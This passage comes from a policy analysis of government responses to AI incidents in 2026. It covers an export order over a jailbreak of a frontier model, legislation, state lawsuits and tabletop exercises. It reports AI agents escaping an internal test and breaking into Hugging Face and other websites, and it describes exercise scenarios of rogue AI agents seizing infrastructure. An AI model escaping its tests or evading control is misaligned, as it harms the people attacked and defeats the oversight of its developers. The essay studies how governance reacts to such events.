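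The grounds are less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). CNN identified Amazon as the source of the jailbreak. When a House committee asked about Amazon's role, the export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

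Kessler also said the department could act so fast because an is-informed letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments review ordinary licence applications, so using the letter meant none of them could veto the action.

In late June the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it withdrew the licence requirement altogether. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical changes had settled the matter.

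The practice continued after the order ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by mid-July the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from both laboratories (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, because a licensing regime that Congress had never voted for grew out of an export law.

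In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a channel about AI catastrophe, calls the order "a clown show" but praises it for smashing the Overton window. One of his hosts, Prakash Narayanan, worried that such unstructured power looked selective and vengeful. Shapira is right on a narrow point. The order showed that a government can switch off a leading model, so it passed Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test of feasibility. But it cut off access without stopping anyone from training a new model, and it is weak evidence of how probable a lasting rule is.

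The same administration had also used its power against Anthropic for being too cautious. According to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Trump told agencies in February to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The two episodes are better evidence that the executive was willing to confront an AI company than that it had come to share campaigners' fears.

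### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped onto the internet during an internal test and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was a focusing event by most definitions, and its early effects were those Birkland would predict. On 23 July, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. WLRN lists a third bill, on tracking AI agents, whose sponsors cited the break-in.

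Most of this material predated the accident. FRONTIER came from a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published on 4 June. As a single bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena, so they split it into 11 bills. That summer the science committee approved the bills sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The Senate was slower. On 29 July, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, postponed votes on AI bills because members could not agree on a package, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. The Senate then went into recess. On 4 September, ten days before it was due to return, Reuters reported that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and that executives had known about it for weeks. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) contrasts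 the series of such disclosures with the Senate's absence.

The German case, a useful comparison with Hugging Face, was unknown outside the company for about four months, so it could not affect policy in that time. AI companies find out about most accidents first, so they have some control over whether and when an accident becomes a political event, unlike an oil company whose tanker has run aground.

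### Insiders, the president and the AI Force

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, confirmed that many colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and offered outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that he would match the offer. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

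Four subscribers to AI services promptly sued, claiming that a coordinated slowdown breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Washington for regulation or an exemption, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*. If the courts agree with them, companies that want to slow down together will need a government's help to do it legally.

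On 13 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said nobody should rush AI legislation. The next day Trump dismissed the fear that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax" and asked when any industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force of his first term. He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with anything bad. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) points out that Congress had to create the Space Force and would have to create any other new military branch.

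The result, on 4 October, was a committee that Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of three other senior officials. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no statement of the committee's authority and no enforcement role. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the committee started work in mid-October, told laboratories to report incidents, and has 120 days to produce a report. The report is therefore due in February 2027. This timetable fits fairly well with Birkland's account of how opponents wait for alarm to fade.

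Trump had also signed an accord with six AI companies on 29 September. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page document that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to review the results. Trump called it "morally binding". It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House and the companies set 31 December for hiring auditors and 31 January for minimum standards for internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The accord is weak, but in signing it Trump endorsed outside audits two weeks after he had spoken of a hoax.

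Congress did less. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Senators had already said that none of the AI bills was moving, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. OpenAI took the largest practical step that month. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, though it could end the pause at any time, and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

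### Abroad and in the states

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit and agreed that safety measures were needed, according to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Baruch and Gromyko, the American and Soviet negotiators on atomic energy, also agreed that safety measures were needed, but not on what they should be. Recognizing a common danger doesn't commit either government to any particular measure, though it makes it easier for officials on both sides to open talks.

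On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three years earlier, the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley declaration alongside 26 other countries. That declaration committed them to even less, and the British government had worked for months to get everyone to attend, so comparing the two lists of signatories is an imperfect way to measure goodwill. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the shocks of 2026 had brought governments closer to a treaty.

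On 23 November, António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. The Pandemic Agreement took more than five years from the start of the pandemic to be adopted, and it is still not in force. Guterres's appeal gives campaigners a date to cite, but he can't make any government negotiate.

American states went further than the federal government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Newsom signed two more California laws on 9 September, one to certify independent AI evaluators and another to register auditors. States also went to court. Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. California sued the company on 16 November over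 the July break-in, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A state attorney general can sue without the legislature's consent, and a judge can order a company to change its conduct, so the courts may set rules for OpenAI before Congress does.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau and colleagues note that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. Within about a month, Congress had the three competing bills described earlier. A new House caucus on AI safety has leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members. It plans to investigate AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on what to do.

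None of this had become law by 4 December, and neither had any other major federal proposal on frontier AI. The House had passed a bill on electricity for data centres by 417 votes to 3, so Congress was not too divided to legislate on anything connected with AI. Every voter pays for electricity, and members of both parties could support lower prices without saying whether they believe in superintelligence. To support a frontier bill, they have to take a side on that question and oppose a president who has called the danger a hoax.

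The government acted quickly after another scandal. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, the data centre company that was the focus of the chip-smuggling allegations. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant effort so far to control AI-related exports. The department must have been preparing such a detailed rule before the scandal, but it chose that moment to publish it. Leaders of both parties in the House also backed adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, as fear of China drew support from people who had not been moved by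 fear of AI.

### How fast each response came

| Shock | Response | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Biden's executive order | The president | 11 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU rules for general-purpose models apply | European Parliament and member states | 32 months |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Days |
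| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Bills introduced in the House | Their sponsors | Under a month |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Federal law | House, Senate and president | None in over four months |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | White House accord | The president and six companies | 17 days |
| Nvidia scandal, 29 October 2026 | Chip rule | Commerce Department | 18 days |

Response times correlate much more closely with the third column than with the seriousness of the shock. A disputed jailbreak that had harmed nobody led to a binding order within days, while a real break-in at another company led to no federal law. This looks like the friction that Baumgartner and Jones describe. The table somewhat overstates the speed of the fast responses, because nobody outside government knows when officials started drafting them.

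Acting quickly also had drawbacks. The Fable order skipped the usual review by other departments, gave the company no detailed reasons, and lasted less than three weeks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, complained that the government now makes major policy in private letters to single companies. A slower process might have led to a different decision, or to the same one with reasons that other developers could learn from.

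### Accidents, insiders, elections or rising capability?

The events of 2026 came so close together that separating their effects is partly guesswork. A few gaps in the sequence help.

AI capability rose between April and early June without any known accident, yet Trump returned to a version of the testing policy he had abolished. Rising capability alone can therefore push even a hostile administration toward testing, though the DeepSeek episode had pushed the same administration away from it. The response depended on whether officials saw the new capability as a danger from American models or as a lead that China might take.

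From late July to early September, after a serious accident but before the insiders spoke out, Congress produced bills and a committee postponed a vote. The bills to ban superintelligence also date from this period. Sanders and Casar announced theirs on 3 September, and Alex Sobel introduced his in Britain on 8 September, so neither can have been a reaction to Amodei's essay.

The company chiefs made their pledges days after Coxon resigned, and the White House accord came soon after. These steps took three weeks, while the break-in had not produced them in two months, but pressure from insiders may not have been the only cause. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident the day after Coxon resigned, and news that OpenAI's agents had reached American government websites broke on the day OpenAI paused training. The pledges look like a response to insiders, and the pause looks like a response to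 an incident. The accord could be a response to either, and probably owes something to the election campaign too.

The election had the clearest effect on the text of a bill. FRONTIER, introduced after the break-in, would have overridden state safety laws, and neither the accident nor September's warnings changed that. On 19 November, 16 days after the Democrats won, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that lets stronger state laws stand. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not signed on. Democrats had been preparing bolder proposals since before the vote, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, so part of the effect came from expecting to win. One of these proposals, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would make any AI company worth $1 billion or more ask Congress for permission to operate. The election gave some members less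 reason to compromise on the issue the accident had raised. Luca and colleagues likewise found that the gun laws passed after a mass shooting depended on which party was in control, with a clear increase in laws loosening gun restrictions only under Republicans.

### Did the window move?

Doug Fiefia's primary campaign was an unusually direct test of whether, in Lehman's terms, a politician can support AI rules and survive the next election. Four months after the White House condemned his AI bill, he challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Utah voters surely weighed other issues too, but defying a Republican president on frontier AI did Fiefia no visible harm with them, and other Republicans have noticed the political opportunity. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for FRONTIER, now supports a kill switch for models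 that "go rogue". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has argued in Transformer that his party needs AI safeguards to win in 2028.

Testing, audits and emergency powers to stop a model probably did become more politically acceptable. There is much less sign of this for the more radical designs. The superintelligence ban became a bill, but a bill needs only a sponsor, and Sanders and Casar were already well to the left of most of their colleagues. No government has endorsed MIRI's treaty or a joint laboratory.

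The international response was mostly talk. It includes an accord that isn't legally binding, a task force without stated powers, and a Paris Call that applies where appropriate. But what happened to Anthropic's customers on 12 June went beyond talk, as did the state laws that companies must now obey.

A third reading, that executive power grew but institutions did not, fits the federal record best. Without new legal authority, officials took control of who could use the most advanced models. Meanwhile, the one federal body with the expertise to test those models lost its leaders, and two former officials told the Associated Press about a request that its staff report informally to the White House. This is the reverse of Higgs's ratchet, because there is no new agency and hardly any constituency to preserve the power. A president can end the practice by sending no more letters, and a court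 could end it by ruling that export law does not authorize it.

The MONITOR Act would give the practice a statutory basis. On the night it switched off Fable, Anthropic asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe models. But the act would take away the president's freedom to decide case by case, and he can veto it.

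## Preparing institutions before a crisis, and the dangers of doing so

Several groups want governments to prepare better tools than export-control letters before the next AI shock. They disagree about what to prepare and whether to count on a shock.

### Chatham House's second-best plan

In their Chatham House paper of March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global rules on frontier AI are close to impossible today. They think such rules may become possible only once a crisis makes doing nothing worse than cooperating. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it has little reason to accept one. China cannot accept inspectors examining its models' confidential weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they call their plan "second-best" to an agreement reached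 before one.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, came to much the same view after writing ten scenarios of AI's future. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* stresses that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its owner is training there. Scenario writers choose what happens, so this is expert opinion and doesn't test the idea.

Wilkinson and colleagues would first prepare a set of off-the-shelf treaties. Governments would settle the core obligations in calm times, keep the rest in modules that they could match to the crisis, and rely where possible on existing bodies for enforcement. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, the chemicals that replaced CFCs. A complete American-led draft had been ready for years. Kigali is good evidence that a draft saves time, but no crisis preceded it. The American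 and Chinese presidents had agreed through ordinary diplomacy in 2013 to work together on these chemicals.

A bigger difficulty is that to settle the core of a treaty, governments would have to agree on its main obligations and, in general terms, on compliance. MIRI could write a complete treaty because it didn't have to negotiate with anyone. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments can't reach that kind of agreement on AI now, so they propose postponing the hardest questions, including enforcement, who pays, and limits on sovereignty. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement also postponed the hardest question, and they are still arguing about it.

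Procedures inside existing organisations would be easier to set up than new institutions. Without a new treaty, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and the UN's office for digital technology could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree on red lines, or risks they consider unacceptable, and to decide in advance what happens when somebody crosses one. Domestically, governments would automatically gain temporary powers to demand data from companies and restrict their operations when defined conditions were met. This only works if officials can recognise those conditions. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that "loss of control" appears in California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and companies' own policies, although policymakers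 have no shared, usable definition of it. Until they have one, somebody will still have to judge whether the conditions have been met, so the powers won't activate automatically.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving AI safety institutes formal crisis duties and having the institutes' international network host emergency teams of experts. They consider this a better starting point than a CERN for AI. The plan's weak point is the American institute, which has little money and no permanent director. They also recommend private channels between scientists and between governments, the latter modeled on the Moscow–Washington hotline. These channels are probably the most achievable items on the list.

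### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that domestic governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate it well later. Their reasons are that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what dangers it will bring, and that a competent agency takes years to build.

Their proposals are mostly about information and staff. Developers would report to a federal office on their most advanced models. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Independent auditors would come later. Congress would fund the government's testing institute and establish it in law, and a reserve of private experts would be on call for emergencies.

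Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. They give the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like it without warning would probably have been legal, so a law that covered only reports of lawbreaking would not have protected an employee who reported the danger.

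Some rules could be written in if-then form, taking effect only when a specified event occurs. Agencies would define which models are covered, because they can update a definition faster than legislatures can. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. California would have needed a new law to cover a model trained for that amount.

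Much of this overlaps with the Chatham House plan, which would also strengthen the testing institutes and get more information out of companies. But Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out the broader emergency powers that Wilkinson and colleagues want, and they propose measures that would be useful even if no crisis came. They consider a treaty against frontier AI a bad idea with no realistic chance of adoption in the near future, but they ask its supporters to back their measures in the meantime.

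People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable have a good reason to hesitate, because an option to stop is only valuable while someone can still use it. If the first clear proof of danger is a system that nobody can shut down, an agency that waits for proof will act too late, however good it is. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being sufficient once serious risks appear, but they rely on the government to notice in time.

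Their argument about cost is also weak. They say that even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to powerful AI would justify the money many times over. The same reasoning would justify almost any measure without serious side effects, so it doesn't help a government decide where to put its limited number of good engineers.

### Getting a proposal heard

Drafts and agencies need people to promote them. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that the content of American crisis laws comes almost entirely from existing proposals and from people officials already trust. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body advising on cyber defence, published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in 2020. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. By gabsherm's estimate, the government carried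 out roughly 80 percent of the recommendations within five years.

The practical advice is to get to know congressional staff years in advance and to circulate proposals short enough to start a negotiation. Campaigners should also explain the problem beforehand, so that officials and journalists can understand the event when it happens. This last step is probably the most useful, because people who have never heard of AI agents escaping a test could easily mistake the first serious case for an ordinary hack.

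All three of gabsherm's examples, which also include the 2008 bank bailout and the Patriot Act, came from proposals inside government, so they are better evidence that prepared officials can shape crisis laws than that outside campaigners can. A law also passed in all three cases, so the examples can't show how many well-prepared proposals never became law.

### What officials do in simulated crises

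Tabletop exercises put officials and experts in an invented emergency and record what they decide. Rich Girven of RAND, an American research institute, says RAND held 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year, with more than 1,400 player hours. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total number of runs is now in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a game in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and utilities and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now seizing factories.

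The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could have turned an AI accident into a war. All four groups called international cooperation, including with China, vital against a rogue AI, and thought having a back channel ready would help. But no Chinese team took part, so the exercise could not test whether Beijing would respond.

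Players in RAND's exercise mostly asked for ways to trace an attack, shut down selected systems, restore essential services and strike back at the AI. The published list of requests includes no treaty, licensing agency or joint laboratory. In every group, some players also wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI for defence. The lack of institutions on the list is weak evidence of what people would want in a real crisis, since RAND designed the exercise to identify capabilities and response plans. The wish to continue AI research is stronger evidence, because players expressed it in response to an AI running out of control.

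*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a second scenario, about a race to artificial general intelligence. Players hear that China will spend $200 billion to get there within 12 months. Then an American company says it has got there first and asks for government support. Players who thought the winner would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Since everyone heard the same news, the difference came from what players already believed about the race.

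In a third scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran this scenario ten times with 119 participants for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance. One of the main unresolved disputes was whether to restrict AI models at all or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

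European officials came closest to asking for what Chatham House recommends. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model that the players' government had paid for, so acting against its developer meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its leverage.

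In the exercises, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they should have been responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. Afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance, independent experts to evaluate models, and multilateral frameworks that could start quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercises, would benefit from more demand for independent testing. But officials faced the same problem of relying on a company's word after the actual break-in at Hugging Face.

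There has also been little planning for the aftermath of an accident. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive research on preventing loss of control over AI systems, but very little on what to do once a system is operating outside human control. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, has proposed that AI companies take part in regular exercises and help update the federal cybersecurity agency's incident-response playbooks. These plans would help contain an accident but wouldn't settle what rules should follow it.

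### Why waiting for a warning shot is risky

A warning shot has to meet several conditions before it can lead to limits on superintelligence. It has to happen, and early enough for governments to act. People have to find it vivid, sudden and surprising, and they have to blame AI. They also have to conclude that developers should stop or slow down, when they could just as easily conclude that they need better AI for protection. Finally, somebody needs to have a workable response ready. The table gives rough judgements of how two possible shocks and one real one meet each condition except the last.

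| Test | Pandemic made with AI | AI attack on power or fuel supplies | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Uncertain | Yes | Happened |
| Early enough | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Vivid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sudden | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Surprising | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Blamed on AI | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Turns people against more powerful AI | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain |

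The pandemic would be by far the deadliest of the three, but investigators might never connect it to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with a model's help need not carry any trace of the model. A careful attacker would also avoid models whose developers keep records. Even if investigators proved the connection, governments would want AI for vaccines and monitoring, much as the players in RAND's pandemic scenario turned first to biological surveillance.

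An attack on infrastructure would be easier to notice. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline and drivers across the American southeast queued for petrol. But people have expected attacks like this for years, and the obvious response is to buy better defences, including AI ones. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If they do, each new one may look too much like the last to change policy.

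The danger may not arrive at a single moment. Participants in a January meeting organised by the Federation of American Scientists, including the Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on one technological milestone (FAS, 2026). The risks grow as systems become more capable and autonomous. By the time a disaster is bad enough to convince everybody, hospitals, banks and armies may depend on the systems that governments would have to switch off. A shock can also speed up the AI race, as Sputnik sped up the space race, if people see it as proof of what a rival can do.

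However, a warning now looks more likely than many early writers on AI risk assumed. They often expected a system to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Today's models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so they can attempt something dangerous and fail. The July break-in was a public example, and it led to bills. But people who want strict limits can't know whether a larger warning will come, and the return to AI testing in the spring of 2026 happened without one.

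### A chain of probabilities

A simple calculation shows why preparation matters and why it can't do everything. Suppose a new institution requires four things: a shock that comes in time, clear attribution to AI, a design that is ready, and favourable politics. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. With invented values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the chance of getting all four is

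0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045

or 4.5 percent. If campaigners raise readiness from 0.5 to 0.9, it becomes

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081

or 8.1 percent. Preparation has nearly doubled the chance, which is a large return on drafting and relationships. But even a perfect design would bring it only to 9 percent. Raising the politics figure from 0.3 to 0.54 would do as much as all that work on readiness.

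None of these numbers is an estimate, but evidence could improve some of them. Incident records and safety tests can help in judging how likely a timely shock is, though the most serious shocks have no precedent. For attribution, investigators could measure how often they establish AI's role in real attacks. Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the largest gap in governing AI-assisted cyberattacks is the lack of evidence about actual misuse, because most effort has gone into testing what models could do. Readiness is the easiest to check, because someone can find out whether a text exists, whether lawyers have reviewed it and whether the relevant officials have read it. For politics, vote counts and anonymous surveys of legislators would help, but nobody can know who will be president when the shock comes.

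The probabilities also affect one another. A draft that Republicans and Democrats wrote together could have better political prospects, while one from a group that many officials consider extreme could have worse ones. The chain also leaves out the possibility that governments adopt institutions without a crisis. If that route has even a 5 percent chance, it's as promising as the crisis route without preparation.

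### Rushed laws and powers that stay

The calculation treats adoption as success, but a crisis can also produce an institution that does harm. The 2008 bank bailout began, in gabsherm's account, with a short plan that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. In the three-page version sent to Congress, the Treasury asked for $700 billion and a ban on court review of the secretary's decisions. Congress took about two weeks, allowed court review and added an inspector general. The Treasury then spent much of the first money on bank shares, although it had presented the plan as a way to buy bad mortgage assets. Having a text ready sped up the law but didn't ensure that it fit the problem, and the worst clause, the ban on court review, was removed only because Congress slowed down.

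Preparing early carries the opposite risk, that officials will guess wrong about the technology. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 home audio recording law that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. For AI, this is a reason to prepare procedures and people before drafting detailed technical limits.

Emergency powers are the most serious danger because they often outlast the emergency, as Higgs's ratchet predicts. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan for a different reason. They feared that a government would use them to entrench itself or punish its political enemies. They cite the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, in which the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company. They also note that people might want the government to have exactly those powers in a real emergency. A testing team is much harder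 to abuse than a power to cut off a company.

Wilkinson and colleagues would keep emergency powers but subject them to scrutiny, transparency and judicial limits. Courts are an uncertain safeguard, however. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic unconstitutional, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

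Expiry dates are the usual remedy, and the Patriot Act is a fair test of them. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the provision came up for renewal in 2015. The deadline helped by forcing a vote, but legislators used it well only after they knew what the government was doing.

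It also matters who has to act when an emergency power is due to expire. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. An AI emergency power that Congress had to vote to renew would be harder to extend out of habit. The testing agency itself could be permanent, which would give companies and staff a reason to invest in it, and only its emergency powers would expire.

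### Who benefits, and who is left out

Whoever is best prepared benefits most from a crisis, and in AI that is often the companies. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. Anthropic already has a draft bill that would let the government block a model only in extreme cases. After an accident, Congress might adopt something like it only because it was already written. Safety groups that follow gabsherm's advice would be seeking the same advantage, and an official who believes in their cause may give their draft just as little scrutiny.

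Public debate before a crisis is the best protection against this. If rival drafts have been published and their drawbacks and likely abuses debated, legislators in a hurry at least know what they are choosing between. Campaigners who keep a draft quiet to deny opponents time to organise would be making a mistake if they want the institution to last, because opponents will find its weaknesses later anyway, when they have the votes to repeal it.

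Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues want to avoid repeating this. They suggest regional crisis centres, shared laboratories for investigating incidents, and planning help for countries with few regulators. But the path they consider most feasible begins with emergency teams from allies that already share intelligence, which would again exclude most of the world at first. The European officials in the RAND exercises faced the same choice between keeping information within a small trusted group and sharing it widely, even with possible adversaries. A small group can act sooner, but countries that did not help write the rules have less reason to follow them.

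People whose plan depends on a disaster may come to hope for one. Some people who worry about AI say openly that they hope for a warning shot. Almost none of them would cause one, but someone whose plan needs an accident has a reason to exaggerate ambiguous test results or put less effort into preventing small failures. If the public suspected that campaigners welcomed deaths, it would have good reason to stop listening to them.

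Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable, but this doesn't remove the incentive to want one. It helps more to choose preparations that are valuable even if no crisis occurs, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, independent testers and a working communication channel with the Chinese government. A treaty that nobody will discuss until people have died meets this standard only if its authors also use it now to find out what governments object to.
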